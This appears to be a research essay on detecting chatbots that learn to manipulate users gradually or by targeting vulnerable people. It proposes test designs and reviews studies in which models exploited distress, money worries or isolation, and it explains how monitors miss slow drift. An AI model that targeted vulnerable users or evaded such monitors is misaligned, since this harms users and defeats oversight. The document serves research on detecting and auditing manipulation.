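Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks from its most advanced models. The current version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), sets a threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts over the course of interactions. The change must also be likely to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google labels the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

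Before releasing a model that reaches the threshold, Google must make a written case that it is safe and decide internally that the remaining risk is acceptable. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, criticises the framework for still relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

The phrase "over the course of interactions" in Google's framework could cover influence that takes months. But the framework treats manipulation as misuse, in which somebody deliberately uses a model to cause harm. Its separate section on misalignment covers models that might evade oversight and undermine human control. A chatbot that isolates users because isolated users renew their subscriptions more often fits neither description well, although Google says its other safety practices address risks outside the framework.

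Google DeepMind applied this threshold in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) and found that Gemini 3 Pro was better at manipulation than material without AI, but not significantly better than earlier models. It did not reach the level at which Google would investigate further. According to the report, the framework covers harmful outcomes, so how often the model uses manipulative tactics does not determine whether it reaches the threshold. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page now includes a newer model, Gemini 4 Argon, with an update listed for October 2026.

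xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI, by contrast, stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and left it to usage policies and rules for its models' behaviour. In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had thresholds for weapons and automated AI research but none for persuasion.

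### What the law requires

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulative uses of AI, including subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the ban applies only if the practice causes or is likely to cause significant harm. According to the Act's recitals, which explain its articles, this harm can accumulate over time and need not be intended. The ban could in principle cover gradual manipulation that a chatbot has learned, but someone would have to show that the chatbot caused the harm, and Article 5 doesn't prescribe a test for that.

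Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to assess four kinds of large-scale risk, including harmful manipulation. The code defines manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. A chatbot that made millions of people slightly lonelier might qualify as a large-scale risk, but a five-turn test would be unlikely to detect that effect.

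American states have concentrated on companion chatbots. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a Virginia state commission on technology, counts about 100 bills in 34 states in 2026. Governors had signed 16 of them by the end of July, and Congress had not passed a federal law. New York and California passed laws in 2025 that were in force by January 2026. New York requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect and respond to suicidal thoughts or self-harm. California requires companies to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. For minors, it also restricts sexual content and requires a reminder every three hours to take a break.

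Many of the newer laws follow California's. They typically require chatbots to disclose that they aren't human, refer people in crisis to a helpline and limit manipulative design features for minors. Companies often have to report safety figures and incidents too. But JCOTS finds that commercial chatbots still lack independent, verifiable safety testing. It also warns that the laws' long lists of exceptions may exempt mainstream chatbots from some of them.

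These rules mostly target an acute crisis or a very long session. Nora's conversations could each last ten minutes, so she would never see the reminder even if it applied to adults. JCOTS does take a chatbot's memory into account. It suggests that lawmakers could exempt chatbots that don't let users resume a conversation with retained memory, instead of exempting whole categories such as customer service. It also recommends that companies file assessments of emotional and relational risks with the state, which would give regulators a reason to ask what happens after the first conversation.

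## Tests that could detect gradual or targeted manipulation

Five designs could detect influence that builds up over many turns or affects only a few users, which current tests mostly miss.

| Design | What it needs | What it would show | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired users | The model before and after training | Whether training taught it to target a kind of user | Testers choose the wrong sign of vulnerability |
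| Replay | Saved conversations and a way to rerun the model | Whether early turns caused later success | The user would have written something else |
| Running sum | A score for every turn, kept across sessions | Slow drift that no single turn reveals | Noise or honest influence sets off the alarm |
| Matched horizons | The means to train several copies of a model | Whether rewarding later turns causes preparation | Long-horizon training learns nothing at all |
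| Long-term trial | Many consenting users and several months | Whether people end up worse off | Harm to a few disappears in the average |

### Paired users before and after training

Suppose a chatbot has learned to target 2% of its users and gives harmful replies to 80% of them. Only 1.6% of all users then receive a harmful reply (0.02 × 0.8), so an average score hardly changes. An auditor who samples conversations at random, one per user, needs 149 of them for a 95% chance of including at least one targeted user, because the chance of missing them all is $0.98^{149}$, just under 5%. For a 95% chance of including a harmful reply, the auditor needs 186 conversations, and must still recognize the reply as harmful.

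If testers know what marks the targeted users, 20 conversations with such users should produce about 16 harmful replies. To find out whether the mark matters, they can write pairs of messages that differ only in one sign of vulnerability and send both to the model before and after training. If $h$ is the share of harmful replies, the targeting effect is

$$\tau = (h_{\text{after}} - h_{\text{before}})_{\text{vulnerable}} - (h_{\text{after}} - h_{\text{before}})_{\text{control}}.$$

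If harmful replies rise from 3% to 80% for vulnerable users and from 3% to 5% for the others, τ is 77 − 2 = 75 percentage points. Subtracting the change for the other users removes any general decline in the model's behaviour. Such a test could reveal the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues found in one of their chatbots. After training in which 2% of users were gameable, it treated two almost identical users differently because of their described character traits.

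*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same formula to study a hidden instruction rather than training. The researchers wrote 540 everyday decisions, such as whether to take a $150 travel voucher or a $420 refund from an airline. They recorded which option each of 15 models normally recommended, then secretly told it to promote the other one. Some customers wrote "Money is extremely tight for me right now", while their counterparts wrote that money was not an issue. A reply counted as exploitative if it used the customer's disclosure as a reason or as pressure to take the promoted option, decide immediately or stop asking others.

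Across nine open models, the instruction raised exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers short of money than for their counterparts, and by 6.7 points more for distressed customers than for theirs. Twelve of the 15 models targeted distress or money worries. Having nobody to talk to made no overall difference, but when models exploited it, they most often offered to be someone the customer could rely on. GPT-6.1-sol almost never promoted the company's option.

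These models got their goal from a prompt and wrote only one reply, so the results don't show what models would learn from a reward. To adapt the test to training, researchers should record the model's normal recommendation before training starts, since training may change what it recommends when given no instruction.

The main weakness of testing with paired users is that testers have to guess which sign the chatbot uses to pick its targets. When Williams and colleagues made favourite colour the only clue, their chatbot learned to target users who liked red, which a test comparing gullible users with independent ones could have missed. Automatic detectors have a similar problem with kinds of disclosure they weren't trained on. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors on three kinds and tested them on a fourth. These detectors ranked an exploitative sales push above an ordinary one 73% of the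 time, compared with 84% for detectors trained on all four.

Detectors also miss more of the exploitation aimed at vulnerable customers, where mistakes matter most. On the open models' replies, they missed 15% to 29% of exploitative pushes aimed at these customers, compared with 8% to 16% of those aimed at others. Jiang and colleagues suggest that comforting and exploitative sentences may share most of their words.

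When harmful replies are rare, more of a detector's alarms are false. Suppose a detector catches 80% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If 9% of replies are harmful, roughly the share in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, about 61% of its alarms are correct. If 1.6% are harmful, only about 21% of its alarms are correct.

### Replaying a conversation without its early turns

Replay involves changing an early reply and running the conversation again to see whether the outcome changes. It could help show, for example, whether Nora would still have renewed her subscription if her chatbot had never asked about Tom.

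In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with conversations about tasks such as mathematics and programming. They kept the user's messages, replaced the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, but there were large changes in both directions. On tasks graded pass or fail, the replacement turned 51% of the failures into passes and 15% of the passes into failures. Padding the replacements to the original length gave almost the same result in a smaller sample, so the effect didn't come from shortening the conversation.

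Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of these, at least one replacement improved the result, and most of those conversations contained several replies whose replacement helped. A test that removes only one turn could therefore miss a preparatory turn if another turn has the same effect. Single runs are also unreliable. When they reran 60 of the most influential replacements twice, only 43 had the same kind of effect every time.

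The bigger problem for detecting manipulation is that a replay keeps the user's messages the same. A preparatory turn works by changing the user, who might have written something different without it. Replaying Nora's messages without the question about Tom would show whether the question affected the chatbot's later replies, but not whether it affected Nora.

Testing the effect on people requires new conversations. At the turn in question, half of the participants could receive the trained agent's reply and the other half could receive the untrained model's reply. The trained agent would then continue with everyone. If 40% of the first group and 25% of the second later accepted the agent's request, the trained agent's early reply would have raised acceptance by 15 percentage points. The test would need about 150 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and almost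 1,500 per group for a difference of 5 points.

Researchers can also change one user message in a real conversation, keep everything before it, and compare the assistant's next replies. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) does this because conversations with fully simulated participants differed from those with real people. Changing "I talked to Tom" to "I have nobody to talk to" would combine replay with paired users, and would show whether a chatbot reacts to a sign of isolation that appears only after several turns.

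### Adding up small changes

Suppose a user's opinion moves 2 points out of 100 on every turn. A rule that allows at most 10 points per turn will never raise an alarm. Factories have a similar problem when a machine slowly goes out of adjustment. Since the 1950s, engineers have dealt with it by keeping a running sum:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - 1)$$

Here $x_t$ is the change on turn $t$ in the direction of concern. Subtracting 1 each turn stops tiny changes from accumulating, and the sum never falls below 0. If the alarm goes off at 10, a drift of 2 points per turn triggers it on turn 10. A drift of 0.9 points per turn never triggers it, although it moves the user 90 points in 100 turns.

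The sum has to carry over between sessions. If it resets after each of Nora's five-turn conversations, it reaches only 5 each time and never triggers the alarm.

Because of measurement errors, detecting drift faster means raising more false alarms. If a user isn't changing but the measured changes vary randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 3 points, the rule will raise a false alarm about every 70 turns on average, which could mean several a week for a heavy user. Raising the alarm level to 20 makes false alarms about ten times rarer, but the drift of 2 points then takes about 20 turns to detect.

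Researchers could obtain $x_t$ by asking people for their opinion after every reply, as in the experiments that traced beliefs turn by turn, but few users would put up with this for months, so an automatic measurement would be more practical. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana, 2025) used linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. The probes were trained on about 100 generated examples of each class and applied to a small Llama model as it processed conversations. One probe estimated after each turn whether a person had been persuaded. It was much faster than prompting a language model and often about as accurate.

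In a conversation about donating to charity, the probe's estimate dropped sharply when the person refused, then rose again when the two said goodbye and wished each other a nice day. A running sum of these estimates would count such pleasantries as influence each time. The probes also detect persuasion of any kind, although Jaipersaud and colleagues suggest using them to study manipulation.

Tests can also score the chatbot's replies rather than the user. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, had a language model play 30 kinds of vulnerable user, such as someone with depression who wants to rely on the chatbot. These simulated users held 810 conversations of up to ten turns with nine chatbots, and another model scored the replies. Concerning behaviour increased as conversations went on, often because validation or reassurance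 reinforced the problem the user already had. Healthy simulated users who made the same kinds of request received less concerning replies.

The simulated users were told to provoke failures, so their own escalation may account for part of the increase. Weilnhammer and colleagues also report that intervening early in an escalation reduced concerning behaviour, which suggests the earlier turns mattered.

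The scores were only moderately reliable. The correlation between the model's scores and clinicians' ratings was 0.49, slightly higher than the 0.41 between two clinicians. Consistent errors accumulate in a running sum, while random ones partly cancel out. A judge that scores every warm reply one point too high would eventually raise an alarm about any long, friendly conversation.

### Auditing reward schedules and response policies

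Some systems steer people by choosing when to reward them. *Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that looks for signs of this in people's choices. It fits a tiny neural network with four hidden units to each person's record, then calculates where the person's preference would settle if the same event kept repeating, such as choosing one option and getting no reward.

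George and colleagues tested the method on two simple tasks in which an agent trained with reinforcement learning had steered people. The tasks were similar to the first two games that Dezfouli and colleagues used. In the task with two options, the settling point after unrewarded choices moved from −0.24 to +1.11, so the preference reversed. They found no significant change in how people responded to rewards. They propose flagging anyone whose settling point leaves the normal range, which might happen before the person's behaviour visibly changes.

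This method could suit apps in which people repeatedly choose between a few options. Conversations don't have a fixed set of options, and nobody has tested the method on dialogue. A new job or a bereavement can also change how a person makes decisions, so an unusual settling point would be a reason to investigate, not proof of manipulation.

In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead looked for changes in the chatbot, using about 47,000 turns from conversations with GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika. A language model sorted users' messages into five categories, such as inner distress or a request for help, and the chatbots' replies into seven, such as advice or a follow-up question. The researchers then used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour, to estimate how likely each chatbot was to answer each kind of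 message with each kind of reply.

Over four weeks, 110 people talked with a GPT-4.1 chatbot that remembered earlier sessions. When users expressed inner distress, the probability that the chatbot asked a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week. Replies that set a boundary or referred the user elsewhere became more common. Changes in how often users sent each category of message didn't explain this, although what they wrote within each category may have changed. A test confined to the first session would have missed the trend, though asking fewer questions isn't manipulation.

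The audit also compared groups of users. GPT-4.1 was 27 percentage points less likely to ask a follow-up question about external problems when the user scored high on depression, anxiety and loneliness. Chu and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory because some groups were small. The two groups also wrote different messages, unlike the paired users.

Chu and colleagues stress that their method can't recover the reward a company used in training. The inferred reward describes the whole product, including its instructions and safety filters. The method also uses only the category of the user's latest message, so it can't detect whether one reply prepared the way for another. This policy audit can show which changes to test with a replay or a training experiment.

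### Matched models with short and long horizons

Only a training experiment can establish that a longer horizon causes a chatbot to prepare users for later requests. Researchers would start with identical copies of a model and give them the same users, reward and amount of training. In half of the copies, they would score each reply only on its immediate reward, and in the rest they would also count rewards from later in the conversation.

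If a chatbot plans its influence, replies that reduce immediate reward but increase later reward should become more common only in the copies trained with a long horizon. Greedy drift and imitation would not produce this difference. Researchers could use replay to check whether these replies do increase later reward.

A third group of copies would make the comparison more convincing. These copies would also receive delayed rewards, but from a randomly chosen other user, so influencing Nora would not increase their later rewards. The size and timing of the rewards would be similar. If these copies prepared users as often as the long-horizon ones did, the cause would have to be something other than the benefit of influencing those users.

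Each group needs several copies because training results vary by chance. With three copies in each group, every long-horizon copy would score higher than every short-horizon copy by luck one time in 20. With five in each group, this would happen one time in 252.

A negative result is hard to interpret. Williams and colleagues found little additional harm when they extended conversations to ten steps, but their training had become unstable. Researchers should therefore include a harmless task that also requires preparation, such as asking about a user's allergies before recommending a recipe. If the long-horizon copies fail to learn this task too, researchers can infer little about the reward from the absence of manipulation. The simulated users also need friends who can influence them, which earlier experiments left out.

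### Long-term trials with consenting users

None of these designs shows whether people end up worse off. To find out, researchers could randomly assign consenting adults to the trained chatbot or the same model without that training, then follow them for several months. Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial shows that such a study is feasible, although their models did not learn from users.

Researchers should measure outcomes that the agent was never rewarded for. An agent rewarded for renewals and reported satisfaction would be expected to score high on both whether or not users benefited. Researchers could record how much time and money people spend on the app and how often they see friends. They could also ask participants to explain the other side of a current disagreement, which would test the kind of judgement that Nora may have lost. They should follow up with everyone they assigned,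 including those who stop using the chatbot, because people who quit may differ from those who stay.

Such a trial must be extremely large if the chatbot manipulates only a few users. Suppose a chatbot lowers the well-being of 2% of users by one standard deviation, a severe effect, and leaves everyone else unchanged. The average falls by only 0.02 standard deviations, and an 80% chance of detecting this requires about 39,000 people per group. If every participant belonged to the targeted 2%, 16 per group would be enough, but the trial would then recruit only the people it is most likely to harm.

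### False alarms from teaching and honest persuasion

A good mathematics tutor could test positive on most of these tests. The tutor gives simpler explanations to a pupil who admits to being lost, and sets an early puzzle that makes a later explanation easier to understand. The pupil's belief in a misconception may fall by a steady 2 points per turn. A model trained with a long horizon should learn to set more such puzzles. These results would show that the influence was targeted or gradual, but not that it weakened anyone's judgement.

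Researchers can reduce such false alarms by defining harmful replies narrowly. Jiang and colleagues' definition of exploitation excluded sympathy, explanations of costs, and the use of a customer's situation to argue against the company's preferred option. But narrow definitions are harder to apply. Their two automatic judges agreed well on whether a reply pushed the company's option (0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) but less well on whether it was exploitative (0.60).

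Testers could also change the facts, since an honest tutor will teach a different answer if the evidence supports it. They could write versions of Nora's story in which her sister has apologized, or in which the subscription duplicates one she already has. If the chatbot still discouraged the phone call and encouraged the renewal, it would not be responding to the reasons for either decision.

This check misses a chatbot that manipulates people into true beliefs or good decisions. To detect that kind of process harm, researchers could reveal the agent's reward and tactics after the conversation, then ask participants whether they still accept the change in their beliefs or decisions. The disclosure has to come before the question because most people in Sabour and colleagues' experiment found the manipulative assistants helpful before they knew about the hidden goal. Even an informed answer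 isn't conclusive, since people may invent good reasons for a belief they were manipulated into.

### Access, privacy and vulnerable participants

A company can run all five designs on its own chatbot, while outsiders can usually test only the finished product. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, found that ChatGPT-4o often reinforced delusions and that ChatGPT-5 did better in many respects but remained sycophantic. Outsiders can compare two versions this way, but they can't determine which part of the training caused the difference.

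Weilnhammer and colleagues used Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model questions another, so the results may also depend on the auditing model. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that the results of automated audits can change with the background material the auditing model receives.

Access to training data matters most when the sign of vulnerability that triggers manipulation is unexpected. Williams and colleagues point out that only those who train a model can check its replies in the situations it was trained on. Other situations may not contain the trigger. An independent auditor could send the company a test to run on its own data and receive only the totals. The auditor would not need to read private conversations, but would have to trust the company to run the test properly.

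Companies could at least disclose what they reward in training. Jiang and colleagues propose that platforms require businesses to register the goals they give their assistants. Their detectors did little better than chance at telling whether a push came from such a goal when the assistant ran on a model they had not been trained on and had been told to hide the goal. With a similar register of training rewards, auditors would not have to infer the rewards from an agent's behaviour.

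Detecting slow change means following the same person for a long time, which creates privacy risks. A company that scores each message as it arrives can keep a running sum, storing only one number per user, but replay requires the full conversation. Chu and colleagues received transcripts, with identifying details removed, from earlier studies whose participants had consented to research use. They paraphrased any excerpts and did not release the raw transcripts. But volunteers choose what to share, so the conversations that trouble them most may be missing.

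The results could also help someone manipulate people. George and colleagues used choices people made before the steering began to partly predict who would be easy to steer (a correlation of −0.60 with their baseline measure). A company could use such a score to select targets, although a regulator could also use it to protect people. Chu and colleagues raise the same concern about their estimates of how chatbots respond to vulnerable users.

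Simulated users let researchers look for severe failures without hurting anyone, so it makes sense to start with them. Trials with people could then begin with adults who are not in crisis and with low-stakes decisions. Researchers should tell participants beforehand that the chatbot may try to influence them, even though this may put them on their guard, and explain afterwards how it tried to.

A safer trial for vulnerable people who already use a chatbot would remove the suspected influence instead of adding it. Researchers could randomly assign some consenting users to a version trained without the engagement reward and leave the others with the current product. Nobody would face more pressure than before, but the comparison group would still be exposed to any harm the product causes, so the researchers would need a rule for ending the trial early.
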